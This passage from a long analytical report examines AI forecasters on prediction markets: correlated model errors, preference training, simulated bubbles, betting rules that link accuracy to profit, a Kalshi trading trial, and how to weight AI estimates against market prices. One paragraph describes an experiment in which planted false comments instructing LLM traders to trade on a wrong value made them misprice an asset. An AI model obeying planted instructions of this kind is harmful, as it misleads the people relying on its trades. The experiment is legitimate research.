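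Nearly all of those calls were unanimous "Buys", and when all three models choose "Buy", they are right or wrong together, whatever their reasons. Zhang also didn't count "Hold" as a call, which removes many milder disagreements. DeepSeek's calls were "Sell" 27.5% of the time overall but hardly ever on the days used in this calculation. The 0.96 therefore overstates how similar the three models usually are. There is still some evidence of excessive optimism. In calm markets, practically all of Claude's calls were "Buys", and 48% of them were right, while 53% of all the stock-days Zhang tracked ended in a gain.

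### Did the models learn these errors from people?

Spiro also compared the models' average error in five subjects with the human crowd's, using questions that Metaculus resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022:

| Subject | Questions | Models' average error | Crowd's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 | +0.079 | +0.001 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | +0.074 | +0.068 |
| Health | 34 | +0.121 | −0.016 |
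| Society | 31 | +0.167 | +0.133 |
| Technology | 16 | +0.249 | +0.250 |

The two columns of errors have a correlation of 0.87. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data, and worries that an AI that learned from the same sources as a person with a biased view will confirm that view.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but five subjects are very few. Without technology, which had only 16 questions, the correlation falls to 0.55. If, by chance, unusually few of the technology events happened, both the models and the crowd would look too optimistic about technology. Another possible explanation is that question writers pick dramatic possibilities that seldom come true, and both people and models fail to allow for this.

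On questions resolved after ChatGPT's launch, the correlation was −0.28. This later sample had only six health questions and eight on technology, and Spiro found in a test that chance could easily have produced the change. The result is therefore weak evidence that people had begun to correct for the models' errors.

### Have models changed what people believe?

Spiro tested whether the models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. He compared the crowd's last forecast on each question before November 2022 with its first after January 2023. The crowd had moved toward the models' forecasts, but it had also moved toward the eventual outcomes, as people do when news arrives. After he adjusted for the outcomes, a 10-point gap between the models and the crowd was associated with the crowd moving only 0.23 points toward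 the models (95% interval −0.27 to +0.73).

The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough for a reliable test, but the published standard error implies that an 80% chance of detection would require about 1,300. The timing is a bigger problem, because the later forecasts were made only a few months after ChatGPT's launch, before the three models in the study existed. A finding of no influence in early 2023 is weak evidence of how AI affects forecasters who consult it every day in 2026.

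Real stock trading provides more direct evidence. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, comparing each with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Trading by private investors fell by 5.6% during outages, so some were evidently using ChatGPT. Stocks also moved together less. One common factor explained 11.4% of price movements across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% at normal times.

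He concludes that ChatGPT makes private investors' beliefs more alike and leads them to overreact. When ChatGPT was available, prices fell briefly after heavy selling by private investors and then recovered, as expected if they had sold too much. Prices did not reverse in this way after buying, and He had no data on individual accounts or on what people asked ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also uses ChatGPT outages and finds that prices absorbed information more slowly during them. In its model, which reconciles the two results, AI adds information to trading but also makes traders' errors more alike, so wider use first improves prices and eventually harms them.

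Even a flawed assistant can help individual forecasters. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), some people forecast with a language model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Their accuracy still improved, according to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field. The experiment measured individual accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the assistant led its users to make the same errors.

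### Preference training and copies of one model

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) built simulated markets in which copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a trivia question was true. The errors of ten copies had a correlation of 0.70, which made the group equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one copy answering alone.

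The researchers traced much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favor the kinds of answers that people or other models have rated highly. They compared versions of the same models, from the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 family, before and after this step:

| Model size | Error correlation before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
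| 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of taking a majority vote among copies of a model. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. If it has a 70% chance of being right on every question, its copies' errors are uncorrelated, and a majority of eleven copies is right 92% of the time. If it always gets the same 70% of questions right, the correlation is 1 and the majority is right only 70% of the time. Preference training moved the models toward the second case by making their answers more consistent between runs.

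This is good evidence that running one model many times adds little. It is much weaker evidence that preference training leads different companies' models to make similar errors, because the before-and-after comparison used copies of the same model. Begin and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.40 among four small models from different developers, compared with 0.68 among copies of the same model. They did not test whether preference training had raised the 0.40 figure. The questions also came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which probably makes shared errors more common than they would be in forecasts of inflation, for example.

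### Bubbles and false news in simulated markets

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested whether language models create speculative bubbles. Six agents repeatedly forecast the next price of an asset that pays a dividend of about 3 per period, with an interest rate of 5%. The current price was

(average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If everyone expects a price of 60, the price is 60, which is also the value of the future dividends, but it rises to 98 if everyone expects 100. Their forecast is then nearly correct even though it is far above the value of the dividends.

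When all six agents in a market used the same model, five of the 15 models tested produced bubbles, defined as prices above 300 for at least three periods. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60 in these markets. People had produced bubbles in five of six earlier experiments. When six different models traded together, about half of the 50 markets had a bubble, although only two of the six models produced bubbles on their own. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini each joined five agents that followed trends. Both began by forecasting 60 but then followed the trend, because agents earned money for predicting the price, regardless of what the asset was worth.

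Traders in a prediction market have less reason to do this, because a contract has a definite end and anyone who holds it until then can ignore how its price moves. But a trader who plans to sell earlier has the same incentive as the agents in the experiment. The result therefore applies more to stocks than to contracts near expiry.

Ross and colleagues found that AI traders could help or harm a market. When they replaced random traders with language models that could see the asset's true value, the price stayed closer to that value. They then showed every model eight comments per round with the false claim that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error grew to between five and seven times the baseline. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether the models follow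 instructions. Real traders would rarely all receive the same false claim in every round.

Simulations show that shared errors can survive in a market and that accurate models can follow a bad trend. They can't show how often this happens on Kalshi or Polymarket, where people and other programs can bet against the models. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, recommends using simulations to generate hypotheses. Evidence about how readily models follow each other is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), another survey, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people, and a different study in which they copied analysts' ratings.

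### The amplification loop

An AI forecaster that only copies a prediction market's price has no reason to trade, because it expects no profit at that price. Copying can leave an error uncorrected, but it doesn't increase the error. Some people fear that AI forecasters will read a biased price, trade on it, and create a worse price for others to read, but this would require the forecasters to add a mistake of their own.

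Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and the true chance is 7%. AI traders with a shared bias toward "yes" would estimate 14% on their own, but they give the market price 75% of the weight and their own estimate 25%. Their forecast is therefore 11%, so they buy. If their buying moves the price halfway to their forecast, it rises to 10.5 cents. They then raise their forecast to about 11.4% and buy again. After ten rounds, the price is about 13 cents. It stops rising at 14 cents, the traders' own estimate, unless some traders start to follow the trend.

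If the models' estimate were 7%, the same process would lower the price to about 7.8 cents after ten rounds. The loop therefore makes a price worse only when the models' shared estimate is further from the truth than the price. The example also leaves out other traders, who could profit by selling at 13 cents. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies a similar feedback in a mathematical model of an election market. The more traders in the model herd, the more the price affects their valuations. This speeds up correction when the price is right but prolongs the error when it is wrong.

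| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The price has a regular error | Measured on Kalshi and Polymarket |
| AI forecasters read the price and keep the error | Models move toward prices they see, but studies have not isolated this effect on regular errors |
| AI traders with a shared error move the price | Simulations, and indirect evidence from US stocks |
| People and other models use the new price | The Financial Times's system used Polymarket odds |
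| The error grows over several rounds | Simulations only |

None of the studies covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance* measured herding among AI agents in live trading. He's method could provide a first test on prediction markets. When a major model goes offline, cheap contracts should become less overpriced if AI traders make the favorite-longshot bias worse, and more overpriced if they correct it.

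## Does a more accurate forecast earn money?

An AI trader makes money if prices are wrong in the direction it expects, by more than its trading costs. A better Brier score than the market's doesn't guarantee this, and a trader can sometimes profit without one. Gu and colleagues report that every agent lost money on leaderboards that turn AI forecasts into trades, although several had scored better than the market. They worked out how being more accurate than the market relates to profit, then tested the result on old forecasts and with real money.

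### From score gap to profit

Their theorem assumes a particular betting rule. For the Brier score, the forecaster buys contracts in proportion to the difference between the forecast and the price. With a forecast p and a price q, that means 4(p − q) "Yes" contracts, or "No" contracts if the number is negative. (The 4 only sets the scale, since a trader can multiply every bet by the same amount.) Under this rule,

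expected profit = score gap + distance term − cost of thin supply

The distance term is the squared difference between forecast and price, so it is never negative. The last term is the extra money a trader pays when the offers at the current price run out. The theorem uses the original 1950 Brier score, so its numbers are twice those on the modern scale.

Suppose the price is 50%, the forecast is 60% and the true chance is 53%. With plenty of contracts on offer at 50 cents:

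score gap = 2 × 0.03² − 2 × 0.07² = −0.008

distance term = 2 × 0.10² = 0.020

expected profit = −0.008 + 0.020 = 0.012

The forecaster scores worse than the market but still makes a profit on average, as a direct calculation confirms. The rule buys 0.4 contracts at 50 cents each. They are worth 53 cents each on average, so the expected gain is 0.4 × $0.03 = $0.012, or 6% of the $0.20 spent. The forecaster scores better than the market price only if the true chance is above 55%, but makes a profit on average whenever it is above 50%.

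Disagreeing with the market earns nothing by itself, even though the distance term seems to reward it. If the true chance in the example were 50%, the score gap would be −0.020 and would cancel the distance term. A forecaster who disagrees at random with fair prices therefore breaks even before costs and loses money after them. Over many contracts, profit depends on whether the forecaster's disagreements with the price match the price's errors. Added information measures something close to this, which is why Benter judged his models by what they added to the public odds.

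Thin supply can turn the profit into a loss. If buying the 0.4 contracts pushes the price steadily from 50 to 60 cents, the average purchase price is 55 cents. The extra cost of 0.020 cancels the distance term, leaving an expected loss of 0.008. The same cancellation always happens with an automated market maker, a program that quotes a price for every trade and raises it as people buy. Expected profit then equals the score gap, so only a forecaster who scores better than the price can expect to gain.

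Kalshi and Polymarket instead match traders' own offers, so the cost of a trade depends on how many offers are waiting. The taker fee in the study by Bürgi and colleagues adds another 1.75 cents to a 50-cent contract, which leaves 1.25 cents of the three-cent advantage. If the cheapest offer is 51 cents, about a quarter of a cent remains.

### Why bet sizes matter

If a forecaster has a better expected score than the price on a single yes/no contract, the forecast is always on the same side of the price as the true probability. A bet of any size on that side therefore has a positive expected profit before costs. With several contracts, an accurate forecaster can still lose money by sizing the bets badly.

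Suppose ten contracts each cost 50 cents. On nine of them, the forecast is 52% and the true chance is 47%. On the tenth, the forecast is 80% and the true chance is 70%. The forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market because the large correction on the tenth contract outweighs the nine small mistakes. But someone who buys one of each contract should expect to lose 27 cents on the nine and gain 20 cents on the tenth, for a net loss of 7 cents. If they instead buy one contract for every percentage point of disagreement between the forecast and the price, they buy 18 contracts across the nine and 30 of the tenth, and their expected result is a gain of $5.46.

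Gu and colleagues give an example in which Kelly betting fails. The Kelly formula sizes bets as if the forecast were true. With three possible outcomes, it divides the bankroll in proportion to the forecast probabilities. Negative numbers in the last column are bets against an outcome.

| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True chance | Contracts per dollar under Kelly | Contracts under the Brier rule |
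|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 80¢ | 10% | 0.8 | −0.32 |
| B | 32% | 10¢ | 10% | 3.2 | 0.44 |
| C | 4% | 10¢ | 80% | 0.4 | −0.12 |

The forecast has a better expected Brier score than the prices because it is less wrong about A. But the Kelly bettor spends 64 cents of every dollar on A and on average gets back a total of only 72 cents, a loss of 28%. A bettor using the Brier rule bets against A, with an expected gain of 14 cents on an outlay of about 22 cents.

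This forecaster gave a 4% chance to something that was 80% likely, so it is accurate only compared with a terrible market. The example shows that Kelly betting can lose money despite a better score, but not that it often does. Gu and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial variations, only their rule guarantees a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster has the better expected score and trading is free. Other rules might earn more in ordinary conditions, and the researchers were not trying to find the most profitable one.

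### Returns on archived forecasts

The simulation applied the Brier rule to the 94,453 archived forecasts by 18 entries whose score gaps appeared earlier. This table splits the return on each dollar spent into the parts due to the score gap and the distance term for some of the entries:

| Entry | Score gap | Distance | Return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% | +27.4 to +50.9 |
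| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% | +16.7 to +42.7 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% | +2.3 to +33.3 |
| Qwen 3.5+, prompt B | −58.4 | +64.0 | +5.6% | −2.1 to +13.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2% | −7.8 to +7.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | −37.5 | +32.0 | −5.5% | −17.4 to +7.4 |

The five entries that scored better than the market price returned between 26% and 39%. Of the 13 that scored worse, five still made money, but only GPT-5.5 with prompt B had a return whose interval was entirely above zero. The other eight lost between 0.2% and 6.8%. GPT-5.4's two terms almost cancel, as they would if its disagreements with the market were random.

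GPT-5.5's return was 16.8%, 7.3% or −0.2%, depending on the prompt. Anyone who picks the best prompt after seeing these results will overestimate its future returns.

Simulated returns depended heavily on the betting rule. For the five most accurate entries, bets of equal size returned 2% to 9%. Sizing each bet by the expected gain relative to the odds returned 11% to 18%, so the Brier rule did best but was not the only one that made them a simulated profit. Kelly betting lost nearly everything for 17 of the 18 entries and gained about 1,250% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation used the full Kelly stake, not the fraction that Benter advised, and allowed borrowing. The result is a good reason not to trust an AI's probabilities blindly, but it doesn't rule out more cautious versions of Kelly.

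A real trader probably couldn't match these returns, because the simulation assumed that bets never move the price. The Brier rule puts the most money where the AI disagrees most with the market, and a price may be far off because hardly anyone is trading at it. In the Dallas rain market described earlier, the simulated trader bought "No" at 5 cents and made 1,900%. A $1,000 bet would have needed 20,000 contracts for sale at that price.

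When forecasts from Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the price by 70 to 90 points, most of the bets lost, but they were so cheap that they returned 198% overall. Much of that profit would disappear if even a few of these prices were out of date or available only for tiny amounts.

### Twenty-six days on Kalshi

To test the rule in real trading, the researchers gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the agent looked at markets closing in 2 to 14 days, searched the web and adjusted its bets. It could sell before a market resolved. The researchers excluded contracts with ambiguous terms and contracts on what public figures would mention.

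The account grew from $200 to $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24.2%. If that figure is also a percentage of the original $200, those six trades produced about 70% of the profit.

In one trade, the agent noticed that an executive order in the news was dated April 18, a day before the week covered by a contract on new orders. It bought "No" at 37 cents while "Yes" was offered at 66 cents. The president signed no orders that week, and the agent made $19.23 on the market. As with the Metaculus question about Nancy Lacore, it gained by checking a public fact against the exact terms of the question.

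Another showcase trade, on the size of the US oil reserve, earned $45.65 but took place in late March. The agent had evidently been trading before the April trial began, and the headline return excludes that period.

An 80% gain in 26 days is not strong evidence of skill. The researchers report an annualized Sharpe ratio (the average return relative to its variability) of 3.35, with a 90% interval from 0.90 to 6.12. But by the standard formula, a ratio of 3.35 over 26 days puts the average daily return only about 0.9 standard errors above zero. The formula may be too harsh because it also counts unusually good days as variability, but a result that depends on a few good days is fragile.

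The trial also doesn't show that the strategy would work with more money. The whole account held a few hundred dollars, yet only 236 of the agent's 396 orders found a seller. Fees came to $26.31, or 13% of the starting capital.

Gu and colleagues write that they were not trying to establish a reliable trading advantage, and they warn readers not to treat the results as trading advice. Kagan's employer, Kalshi, earns fees when people trade, so it benefits if people believe that AI agents can profit there. Anyone can check the theorem, so Kalshi's interest is no reason to doubt it, but independent researchers should repeat the trial.

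### How other AI traders have done

*PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replayed four Kalshi markets from January 2026, on Bitcoin, New York's temperature and American football. An agent running GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, lost 2.77%, while one that traded at random lost 0.13%. The GPT agent lost more because it traded 25 times as many contracts; it lost about 5 cents per contract, compared with about 6 for the random trader. A simple strategy of betting that prices would return to their recent average gained 1.67%, nearly all of it in the Bitcoin market. Four markets and one weak model are too few to rank strategies, but the results illustrate how quickly an agent without an advantage can lose money by trading often.

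*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the AI's forecasts fixed and varied how the agent chose, sized and limited its trades. Better trading controls substantially improved the results in its modest sample.

A developer can also train a model for the wrong kind of accuracy. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the size of the price change. Training made the model more accurate but lowered its returns in simulated trading. A trader who correctly predicts nine moves of 1% and gets one move of 15% wrong is right 90% of the time but still loses money. The Brier score would not have this flaw on a prediction market, because each contract pays either a dollar or nothing. Forecasters can still lose money there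 if they ignore the price they pay for a contract.

In stock and crypto trading, AI agents have mostly failed to show an advantage:

- *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that no agent earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the stock market would explain. A rule that simply followed price trends made more than every agent.
- *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which copies of a Qwen model traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days, plus a successor system. Neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices.
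- In Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models traded US technology stocks, they lost about a third of their money in two weeks, according to *Claude, make me rich*.

These agents traded assets that have no final settlement price, and many ran general-purpose models without special forecasting tools. Their losses are weak evidence of how a specialized forecaster would do on Kalshi, but they are a reason to be suspicious of a few profitable weeks.

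### Who makes money on the exchanges?

Most people who trade on Polymarket lose money. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) covers 588 million trades worth $67 billion. Finance Magnates' *Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading the Odds* reports that about 69% of the 2.4 million accounts lost money, and that the top 1% of profitable accounts, roughly 7,000, took 76.5% of all profits. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* reports that the top 1% of accounts took 91% of profits, or about $23 million, in bets on the November midterms.

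Concentrated profits don't prove that the winners are skilled. Even if every bet were fair, the people who bet the most would have the biggest wins. Many accounts are also hardly used. The Edge Singapore reports that almost half of the wallets active since early 2025 gained or lost less than $10. Akey and colleagues found that accounts which did well in one month tended to do slightly better in the next, but they caution that this may reflect which accounts remained in the sample. The clearest difference was that winners mostly made offers and waited, while losers accepted existing offers.

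A study of 222 million trades by the economist Joshua Della Vedova suggests that picking the winning side more often isn't enough to earn money. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million. Della Vedova concludes that the price a trader gets matters more than forecasting.

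How often a trader picks the winner is a poor measure of forecasting because it ignores the price. Someone who buys only 85-cent contracts loses money even if 80% of them win, while someone who buys at 50 cents and wins 55% of the time earns 10%. Automated traders bought more than eight days before contracts resolved, compared with about three days for casual traders, and this timing accounted for roughly 70% of their advantage. Della Vedova counts early buying as execution, but a trader who buys at 50 cents because the price is likely to reach 85 has also made a good forecast.

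The "automated" label is also a guess based on activity. According to Steve LeCompte, it covers any account with more than 50 trades a day or 1,000 in total. If losing traders tend to quit before their thousandth trade, the heavy traders who remain will look more successful than the whole group that started. The $133 million also averages only about $1,800 across the 73,935 accounts, and we can't tell from the label how many of them used language models.

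On Kalshi, too, takers lose money to makers. Jon Becker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* analyzed 72.1 million trades worth $18.26 billion and found that takers lost 1.12% on average, while makers gained the same amount. Becker attributes the losses to takers' preference for betting on "Yes". *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) found the same preference in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, in markets that mostly resolved "No". Makers' profits from this preference more than covered their losses to better-informed traders.

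An AI forecaster that accepts waiting offers therefore joins the traders who lose on average, and needs a larger advantage to overcome the costs. It could make offers instead, but informed traders will be most eager to accept the ones with wrong prices. An agent that checks the news every two hours, like the one in the Kalshi trial, could leave an outdated offer open long enough for faster traders to accept it.

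### Startups' profit claims

Companies that sell forecasts report the largest profits from AI forecasting. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the founder of Preseen claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls, and to have beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The essay's author believed these claims but published no trading records.

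Preseen's figure would require the money to double about every two weeks. At the already remarkable rate of Gu and colleagues' trial, $35 would have become about $4,400 in the same time. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference if the account received no further deposits. At fair prices and without fees, no strategy has more than a 1-in-57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, because the average final balance would still be $35.

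Without records, though, nobody outside the company can tell whether it added money later or ran other accounts that failed. The profits might also have come from making offers to impatient traders, with little help from the AI's forecasts. FutureSearch's claim is easier to explain by luck. If its portfolio typically varies by 15% a year, a one-year lead of 25 points would be about 1.7 standard errors. Companies also have little reason to mention a bad year.

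Both companies' Metaculus results are independent evidence that they forecast well. Preseen's bot beat every human in a finance tournament, but its rank has varied from third in the spring Metaculus Cup to about 40th partway through the summer one. A good forecasting record also can't confirm the size of a trading profit.

Preseen's founder does not expect to repeat the result. He told the essay's author that his AI had already taken the easy profits on Kalshi and that others with similar systems were now competing for the rest. If he is right, Preseen could publish its old trades without revealing much that is still profitable.

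## When should an AI forecaster trust its own estimate over the consensus?

An AI forecaster can average its own estimate with the market price, as Benter did with his model and the public's odds, rather than choose between them. How much weight its own estimate deserves depends on how accurate it is compared with the price and on whether their errors are similar.

### The best weight

Suppose the price and the AI's estimate are both unbiased. Write σ_q for the typical size of the price's error, σ_m for the typical size of the model's error, and ρ for the correlation between them. If the AI's estimate gets weight w and the price gets 1 − w, the average squared error of the blend is

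w²σ_m² + (1 − w)²σ_q² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_qσ_m

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = (σ_q² − ρσ_qσ_m) / (σ_q² + σ_m² − 2ρσ_qσ_m)

When the errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the earlier rule of weighting each estimate by one over its squared error. Correlation lowers the weight of the less accurate estimate, often by a lot:

| Size of the AI's errors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.77 | ρ = 0.8 |
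|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the price's | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% larger | 39% | 29% | 6% | 0% |
| Twice as large | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 0.77 is Spiro's correlation between language models, used here only as an example of a high value. The weight reaches zero when ρ equals σ_q/σ_m. Above that point the formula gives a negative weight, so the best forecast would move away from the AI's estimate. The table shows zero in those cases because a negative weight is risky to use without a great deal of supporting data.

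These errors are distances from the true probability, which nobody can observe. But chance adds the same amount to both Brier scores on average, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The same weight can therefore be written in terms of things that can be measured:

w = ½ − (AI's Brier score − price's Brier score) / (2 × average squared difference between the two forecasts)

When an AI forecast is blended with the market price, the AI should get more than half the weight only if its Brier score is better than the price's. An AI with a worse score should still get some weight if its forecasts differ enough from the price to make up for the worse score. If w is the AI's best weight, the blend improves on the price's Brier score by w² times the average squared difference between the AI's forecasts and the price.

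### A less accurate AI that earned a third of the weight

The best-known estimate comes from *AIA Forecaster*, which describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Its developers collected 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. They asked about each market as of five dates, which made 1,610 questions. The market price was more accurate than the AI, with a Brier score of 0.111 compared with 0.126. The best blend of the two gave the AI 33% of the weight, with a 95% interval from 12% to 47%. Blending scored 0.106 when the developers forecast each question using weights fitted to the other questions.

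Applied to these figures, the formula implies that the AI's estimates and the price typically differed by about 21 points, so the system was not copying the price. The interval is about as wide as 322 independent questions would produce, which suggests that it accounts for the repeated questions about each market.

Take a contract with a price of 10% and an AI estimate of 20%. With a third of the weight on the AI, the combined forecast is

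0.67 × 10% + 0.33 × 20% = 13.3%

Averaging the log-odds instead, as Benter's formula does, gives 12.7%. The AI's estimate was twice the market price, but the best forecast is only about three points above the price. Recalibrating the price to 8% first, using the overall Polymarket slope, lowers the blend to 12%. The weight should then be refitted, because the developers estimated it with raw prices.

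The main doubt about the one-third weight is leakage, because the AI was forecasting markets that had already resolved and its searches could have revealed the outcomes. When the developers removed search results that seemed to come from after the forecast date, the AI's score barely changed, but they ran this check on ForecastBench questions, not on the markets that produced the weight. They also ran the system on open markets in August 2025, where leakage was impossible. On the 64 that soon closed, the AI scored 0.100, slightly better than the price's 0.111. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show which is more accurate. Without search, the AI scored 0.361, far worse than forecasting 50% every time.

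On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the same method gave the AI 87% of the weight. This figure is not comparable, because the AI's score on those questions matches that of the version that had seen the market price. Its forecasts already combined its own estimate with the price, so adding the price again could improve them only slightly.

### Tests that found almost nothing to add

The preprint *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* reports a much less favorable result. It fits two formulas to resolved questions. The first predicts the outcome from the price alone, so it already includes a simple recalibration of the price. The second also uses the AI's forecast. The paper measures the information the AI adds as the average increase, from the first formula to the second, in the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

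Adding another input to a fitted formula, even a random number, makes it fit past data slightly better. With N questions, the expected gain from a useless forecast is about 1/(2N), or 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.0125 for 40. Subtracting this reduced the AI models' average gain from 0.0046 to 0.0012, so their forecasts raised the probability the formula gave to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. For superforecasters, the corrected gain was 0.091, or nearly 10%.

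The forecasts are public, so other researchers can check the calculation. The preprint also reports two checks. The models' gain was −0.001 when the formulas were fitted on half of one round's questions and scored on the other half. On the 56 questions that the superforecasters answered, the models' gain was −0.003 and the superforecasters' was 0.084.

The result is convincing for the models tested, but most of them were ordinary language models, some as old as GPT-3.5, that ran ForecastBench's standard prompts and did no research of their own. That can be a large handicap. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of several models without recent news had twice the Brier score of the Manifold price from the same date. Outside teams' research systems added somewhat more information on ForecastBench (0.0040), but that advantage disappears when their best round is excluded.

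In a newer test, *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did give the models news. They saved the results of four search services every two days while Kalshi and Polymarket questions were open, then had four language models forecast from the saved pages. On 144 questions, the market price scored 0.176 and the models scored 0.219. A blend with 20% of the weight on the models scored 0.179, and an even split scored 0.189. The formula puts the best weight on the models at about −12%, which in practice means zero.

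With so few questions, that estimate has a standard error of roughly 19 points, so a true weight of 20% would fit both this test and the interval in *AIA Forecaster*. The models also couldn't choose their own searches. Tao and colleagues found that in the cases where the models fell furthest behind, missed public information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did.

The same calculation works with other published scores. Under Gu and colleagues' Brier betting rule, the simulated return is twice the best weight times the distance term, so a forecaster makes money before costs exactly when its best weight is positive.

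| Forecaster | Source of the scores | Best weight for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Gu and colleagues | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | Gu and colleagues | 72% |
| AIA Forecaster | *AIA Forecaster* | 33% |
| GPT-5.1, told to start from the price | Kim and colleagues | 27% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | Gu and colleagues | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | Gu and colleagues | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | Gu and colleagues | −9% |
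| Four models reading saved pages | Tao and colleagues | −12% |

The two highest weights are probably too high, since they belong to the best of 18 entries and apply to the prices a trader would have paid, which can be far from the market's actual estimate. Still, the range is too wide for a developer to reuse a weight from another system.

### Early markets and uncertain prices

The right weight also changes with the question. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, with and without web search. They withheld the price from the models. The table shows how much better or worse than the price two of the models scored with search:

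| Situation | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +16.7% | +8.5% |
| A quarter of the way through | +5.9% | −9.5% |
| Halfway | −13.6% | −34.4% |
| Three quarters | −16.5% | −59.5% |
| Just before closing | −82.9% | −96.0% |
| Price from 40% to 60% | +30.1% | +21.7% |
| Price 10 to 20 points from 50% | +7.4% | −0.1% |
| Price 20 to 40 points from 50% | −18.8% | −43.3% |
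| Price below 10% or above 90% | −69.2% | −106.9% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that few people have traded when a market opens, so the price may not yet reflect public information that a search can find. Later prices reflect more trades and more news.

The late losses look larger in percentage terms than they are, because an accurate price has a tiny Brier score. If an event happens, a price of 97% scores 0.0009 and a forecast of 95% scores 0.0025, so a difference of two percentage points makes the forecast's score 178% worse.

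The lead on uncertain prices may also be partly an accident of the sample, in which 73% of the markets resolved "No". If that share also held for contracts priced near 50%, a forecaster who said 27% every time would have beaten the price by 21%. Claude beat the price by more than that, but GPT-5.2 by only slightly more. There were only 129 uncertain prices, some from the same markets, and the study gives no confidence intervals.

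Leakage could produce the same pattern, since a leaked outcome helps most when the price is uncertain. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the questions had settled. Despite date filters, the results nearly revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. Lee and colleagues also relied on date filters. But even without search, GPT-5.2 beat the price by 12.5% just after markets opened, so leaked search results can't explain the whole early lead.

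Claude disagreed with the price by more than 20 points in 303 cases. It was closer to the outcome in 81% of those with a price between 40% and 60%, but in only 20% of those with a price below 10% or above 90%. At these extreme prices, Claude could be closer only if the unlikely outcome happened. That should occur less than 10% of the time if prices are accurate, but it happened about twice that often. Claude's estimates were much too far from these prices, but moving the prices slightly toward its estimates would have made them more accurate. There were only 81 such cases, several from the same markets, so they don't establish how much weight Claude's estimate should get at extreme prices, but they are a reason to measure that weight before setting it to zero.

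Search improved every model's overall score but worsened scores in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. It helped all ten models on sports and economic statistics, but hurt seven on politics. GPT-5.2's politics forecasts almost matched the market price without search but scored 48% worse than the price with search. Claude did best when it made four to seven searches and worse when it made 13 or more, though this may be because it searched more on harder questions.

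All ten models scored worse than the market price on politics, where Le found Kalshi's largest errors. Both findings can be true because a formula can correct prices that are too close to 50% even if reading more news about each contract doesn't help.

### When the price itself is weak

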